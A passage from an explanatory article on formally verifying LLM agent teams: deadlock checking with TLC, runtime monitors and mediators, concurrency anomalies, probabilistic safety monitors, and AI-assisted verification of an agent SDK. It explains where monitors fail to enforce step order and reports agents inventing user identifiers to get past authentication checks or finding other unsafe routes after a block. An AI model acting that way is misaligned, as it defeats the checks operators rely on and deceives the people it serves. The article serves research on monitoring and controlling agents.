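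One pair, for a software project, shows why ordinary testing could miss the difference. The failed protocol let a developer hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and let the agent that runs the tests hold the build server while waiting for the repository. Its reviewer also stopped after three approvals, even if a developer later needed another review. Without injected faults, both versions met every objective in all three runs. With two faults, the verified version still met them all, but the failed version averaged 70.8 per cent. None of the failed version's nine runs counted as a deadlock or livelock, although TLC had shown that a deadlock was possible.

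### Why verified teams still get stuck

Some teams got stuck while using the verified protocols, even though TLC had shown that these protocols were free of deadlock. The model fixes the order of each agent's steps, but the monitor checks only whether an operation uses a permitted channel, label or lock, so keeping to that order depends on the language model following its prompt.

Suppose two agents both need the repository and the build server, and the PlusCal program has both lock the repository first. If one agent locks the build server first, the monitor accepts the step because that agent is allowed to use both. Each agent can then hold one lock and wait for the one the other holds. TLC never checked this run because the PlusCal program cannot produce it.

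In the notation used for the two inclusions, let E be the set of operations that the topology permits. The monitor guarantees that every run is in E*, the set of sequences of operations from E. The proof covers only the much smaller set of sequences that the PlusCal model allows, so the deployed team can produce runs that are not in the model.

Mutual exclusion does not have this weakness, because the running system uses real locks that make a second agent wait. The monitored teams had no lock violations with either language model, whereas the chat-only teams had 879 with gpt-5-mini and 1,540 with gpt-5-nano.

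Xia and colleagues attribute the monitored teams' remaining failures to agents that departed from the prescribed order. However, their figure of 8.8 per cent also includes livelocks, which TLC did not check for. A reviewer agent that keeps asking for revisions forever is following the verified protocol, so some of the failures may be runs that the model allows.

Xia and colleagues suggest that the monitor could also track each agent's position in its PlusCal program and reject steps taken out of turn. A more general solution is to not rely on the language model at all. *Containment Verification* lets the model attempt any action and proves, for a small agent framework called PocketFlow, that the surrounding software enforces its policy in every case.

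Simplifying the model can create a second gap between it and the real team. Five of the 29 repairs were needed because TLC ran out of time. These repairs lowered the limit on waiting messages or simplified how agents retry, while the simulated tasks kept the full retries. The verified model therefore leaves out some runs of the real team, including runs with repeated failures, where coordination is most likely to break down. Merging states, as in the drone example, would have kept those runs in the model.

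In the paired test, verification clearly helped on tasks whose original fault was a deadlock. Results were mixed on the tasks with time-outs, with no benefit on one and only a moderate benefit on another. One hard manufacturing task counts among the 48 successes, but in a later test TLC could not finish checking it within five minutes at the usual limit of three messages per channel. The version that passed presumably used a lower limit.

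### The cost of strict enforcement

The mediated teams had the fewest deadlocks and livelocks but met every objective in only 44.7 per cent of runs. Xia and colleagues explain that the mediator cannot change course when a tool fails unexpectedly, whereas a monitored agent can try something else. The mediated teams met 78.4 per cent of objectives on average, so many runs must have met most objectives and left the last few unfinished, which fits this explanation.

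A run that stops early need not count as a deadlock. A rigid team can look safe because it stops early, just as a system that does nothing satisfies every ordinary safety requirement. The best arrangement also depends on which model the agents use. Prompt-only teams met more objectives than mediated ones with gpt-5-mini, but fewer with gpt-5-nano.

Dantas and colleagues describe a more extreme case from customer-service tasks. Even with 94 per cent of unsafe actions blocked, agents completed fewer than five per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, or found another unsafe route after a block. This finding comes from a single study.

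Enforcement doesn't always lower task success. Dantas and colleagues also report on Agent-C, which intervenes while the language model is generating a tool call and steers it to a permitted alternative. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and the measure of task success from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. This suggests that when enforcement does lower task success, it is largely because it blocks an action without offering another way to continue.

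### Shared data that changes before an agent acts

The marketplace mediator could sell an item twice if another agent acted between its check and its transfer. With language models, this gap can last from seconds to minutes, because the agent reads shared data, generates text and only then writes its result. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, defines four errors that can follow:

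| Anomaly | What happens |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | The data an agent read changes before the agent writes its result |
| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool that is no longer available when it acts |
| Causal cascade | An agent builds on a plan that another agent later withdraws |
| Tool-effect reordering | The effects of tool calls occur in a different order from the one the agents committed to |

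In a hypothetical example of stale generation, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins to draft a flight booking. While it is drafting, the user changes the date to 21 June. The agent then books the flight for 14 June, although no component has malfunctioned.

Khan defined the anomalies in TLA+, and TLC found an example of each in models with two agents and at most four operations. Khan then wrote detectors in Rust and used Verus to prove that they report an anomaly exactly when a recorded run meets its TLA+ definition. Like trace validation, the detectors cover only recorded runs.

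Stale generation occurred in 1, 35 and 100 per cent of GPT-4o sessions on three kinds of task. Khan designed the first kind to produce a very low rate and the last a very high one, so these figures do not measure how common the problem is in practice. A related fault has occurred in at least one real system, ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, where one update silently overwrote another. Khan reproduced the bug and verified a model of the fix.

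Preventing agents from writing changes based on outdated data is affordable. Locking the data while the language model generates text raised costs by a factor of up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents can instead work without a lock, check before each write whether the data has changed, and discard their work if it has. This added about eight per cent to the number of tokens, the units of text that language models process, on one kind of task, and Khan found no clear increase on the others.

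The formal model assumes that a language model always gives the same output for the same input. Without this assumption, a detected anomaly might not have changed the outcome, because an agent that had read the new date might still have written the same result. Some systems meet the assumption by recording each output and replaying it after a crash instead of generating a new one.

### Finite-state models of single agents

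Other researchers check one agent's possible sequences of actions. AgentVerify, as Dantas and colleagues describe it, places the language model in a finite-state machine and lets it choose any available transition. Temporal formulas express requirements on memory, tools and human involvement, such as that a person must approve every high-risk action before the agent takes it. Dantas and colleagues rate the AgentVerify study at high risk of bias, along with other early work that has thin or unquantified evaluations, so its results are weak evidence that the method works.

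AgentProof extracts a graph of possible steps from programs written in four popular agent frameworks. In a reported evaluation of 18 such workflows, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent failed a requirement for human approval. The check takes less than a second for graphs with up to 5,000 nodes.

AgentProof needs to know the possible steps in advance, but many agents decide on new steps as they go. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while realistic programming tasks can take hundreds. They add that checking agents one at a time cannot reveal problems that arise between them, such as collusion or failures that spread from one agent to another.

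### Adding probabilities

A nondeterministic branch represents a choice the language model makes once in a million runs the same way as one it makes every time. If an unsafe choice is always possible, the checker can only report that the agent may become unsafe. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely this is.

The simplest suitable model is a *discrete-time Markov chain*, a transition system in which each step has a probability and the probabilities of the steps leaving each state add up to one. Requirements are written in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), which *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) describes as an extension of an ordinary temporal logic with probabilistic operators. The formula

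P≥0.95 [G ¬unsafe]

is true in a state if a run from that state avoids every unsafe state with probability at least 0.95. Writing P=? asks the checker for the probability itself.

Suppose that at each step an agent finishes its task with probability 0.09, does something unsafe with probability 0.01, and otherwise carries on. The probability *x* that it never does anything unsafe satisfies *x* = 0.09 + 0.9*x*, so *x* = 0.9 and the formula is false. If the risk per step is really 0.02 and the agent carries on with probability 0.89, then *x* = 0.09/0.11, or about 0.82. An error of one percentage point per step nearly doubles the overall risk, from 10 to 18 per cent. The result depends heavily on where the probabilities come from.

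*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of each step from one state to the next by counting steps in recorded runs. It describes each state by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household agent is in the kitchen. With the agent in the kitchen and the stove off, the next recorded state had the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, a probability of 16.85 per cent. For the final model, *ProbGuard* adds one to the count of every physically possible step, so a step that never occurred in 20 visits to a state with four possible successors has probability 1/24 instead of zero.

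While the agent runs, PRISM calculates the probability that it will stay safe. If the probability falls below a threshold, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt. In household tasks, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent, but task completion fell to 80.4 per cent of its original level. Halting the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 93.60 per cent, but lowered task completion further.

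Wang and colleagues also give a formula for how many recordings are enough to keep the estimate within a chosen error at a chosen confidence level. In their tests on self-driving software, they used 30 recordings per scenario, far fewer than the formula requires. The guarantee also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. A language model's choice depends on the whole conversation, so two moments represented by the same state in the Markov chain may carry different risks.

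Changing the language model or its prompt can also make the old counts misleading. *AgentGuard* (2025) therefore keeps updating its model of the agent while the agent runs. This model is a Markov decision process, which assigns probabilities to the outcomes of each action but does not specify which action the agent will choose.

### Formal languages for messages

The meaning of the messages can also be formalised. *µACP* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) defines a message language for small devices, with four verbs: PING, TELL, ASK and OBSERVE. It translates the more than 20 message types of FIPA-ACL, an older standard for agents, into these four verbs. For example, a request for an action becomes an ASK followed by a TELL reporting that the action is done.

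Their main theorem concerns conversations with finitely many states and limited nesting. For each such protocol P with translation τ(P), and with internal steps left out,

traces of P ⊆ traces of τ(P)

This shows that the four verbs are expressive enough, but the translation could still be unsafe, because τ(P) might also have traces that P forbids. Ruling those out requires proving the opposite inclusion, that every trace of τ(P) is also a trace of P, as in the contest team's final check.

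Mallick and Chebolu also used TLA+ and Coq, a proof assistant, to check safety and limits on resources. They assume that fewer than half of the agents crash and that none is malicious. Their definition of TELL requires the sender to believe what it says, but nobody can check this from a language model's messages.

Even when a theorem proves which strategy is best under a protocol, the protocol may not produce the expected behaviour, because agents may not follow that strategy. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two language models in a type of sealed-bid auction where no bidder can do better than to bid what the item is worth to them. In 30 trials each, one model bid its exact value every time, while the other did so in only 3.3 per cent of trials, although its bids were usually close.

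### Claude and the Claude Agent SDK

Language models can also help verify the software that agents run on. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported using Claude Opus 5.5 on the Claude Agent SDK, the company's toolkit for building agents. According to Tolmach and Klaus, Claude formalised the code in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+, in response to a couple of short prompts. The work produced 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the order of concurrent events).

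Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, call the result good news. Writing a formal model forces its author to make assumptions explicit, which can expose faults even if the model is imperfect.

But the 16 fixes do not prove that the SDK is now correct. Claude based its model on its own reading of the code, and could have left out an error path or wrongly assumed that a function never calls back into itself. Someone must also decide which properties to prove and which operations count as a single step. For a queue that several threads share, the properties could be that items leave in the right order, that no thread can block the others, or that memory accesses are safe.

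Tolmach and Klaus cite evidence that AI systems often make mistakes at this stage. In one study, an AI agent wrote Lean versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of them as well-formed, but only 60.5 per cent matched the original meaning. In another study, language models judging AI-written specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

For stronger assurance, they recommend translating the code with a fixed set of rules based on a precise definition of the programming language. An engineer who finds a mistake in one rule can then correct every translation that uses it. It takes less work to turn the model into a program, run it and the original on the same automatically generated inputs, and compare the results. A difference could reveal an error path that Claude left out, though matching results would not prove that the two are equivalent.
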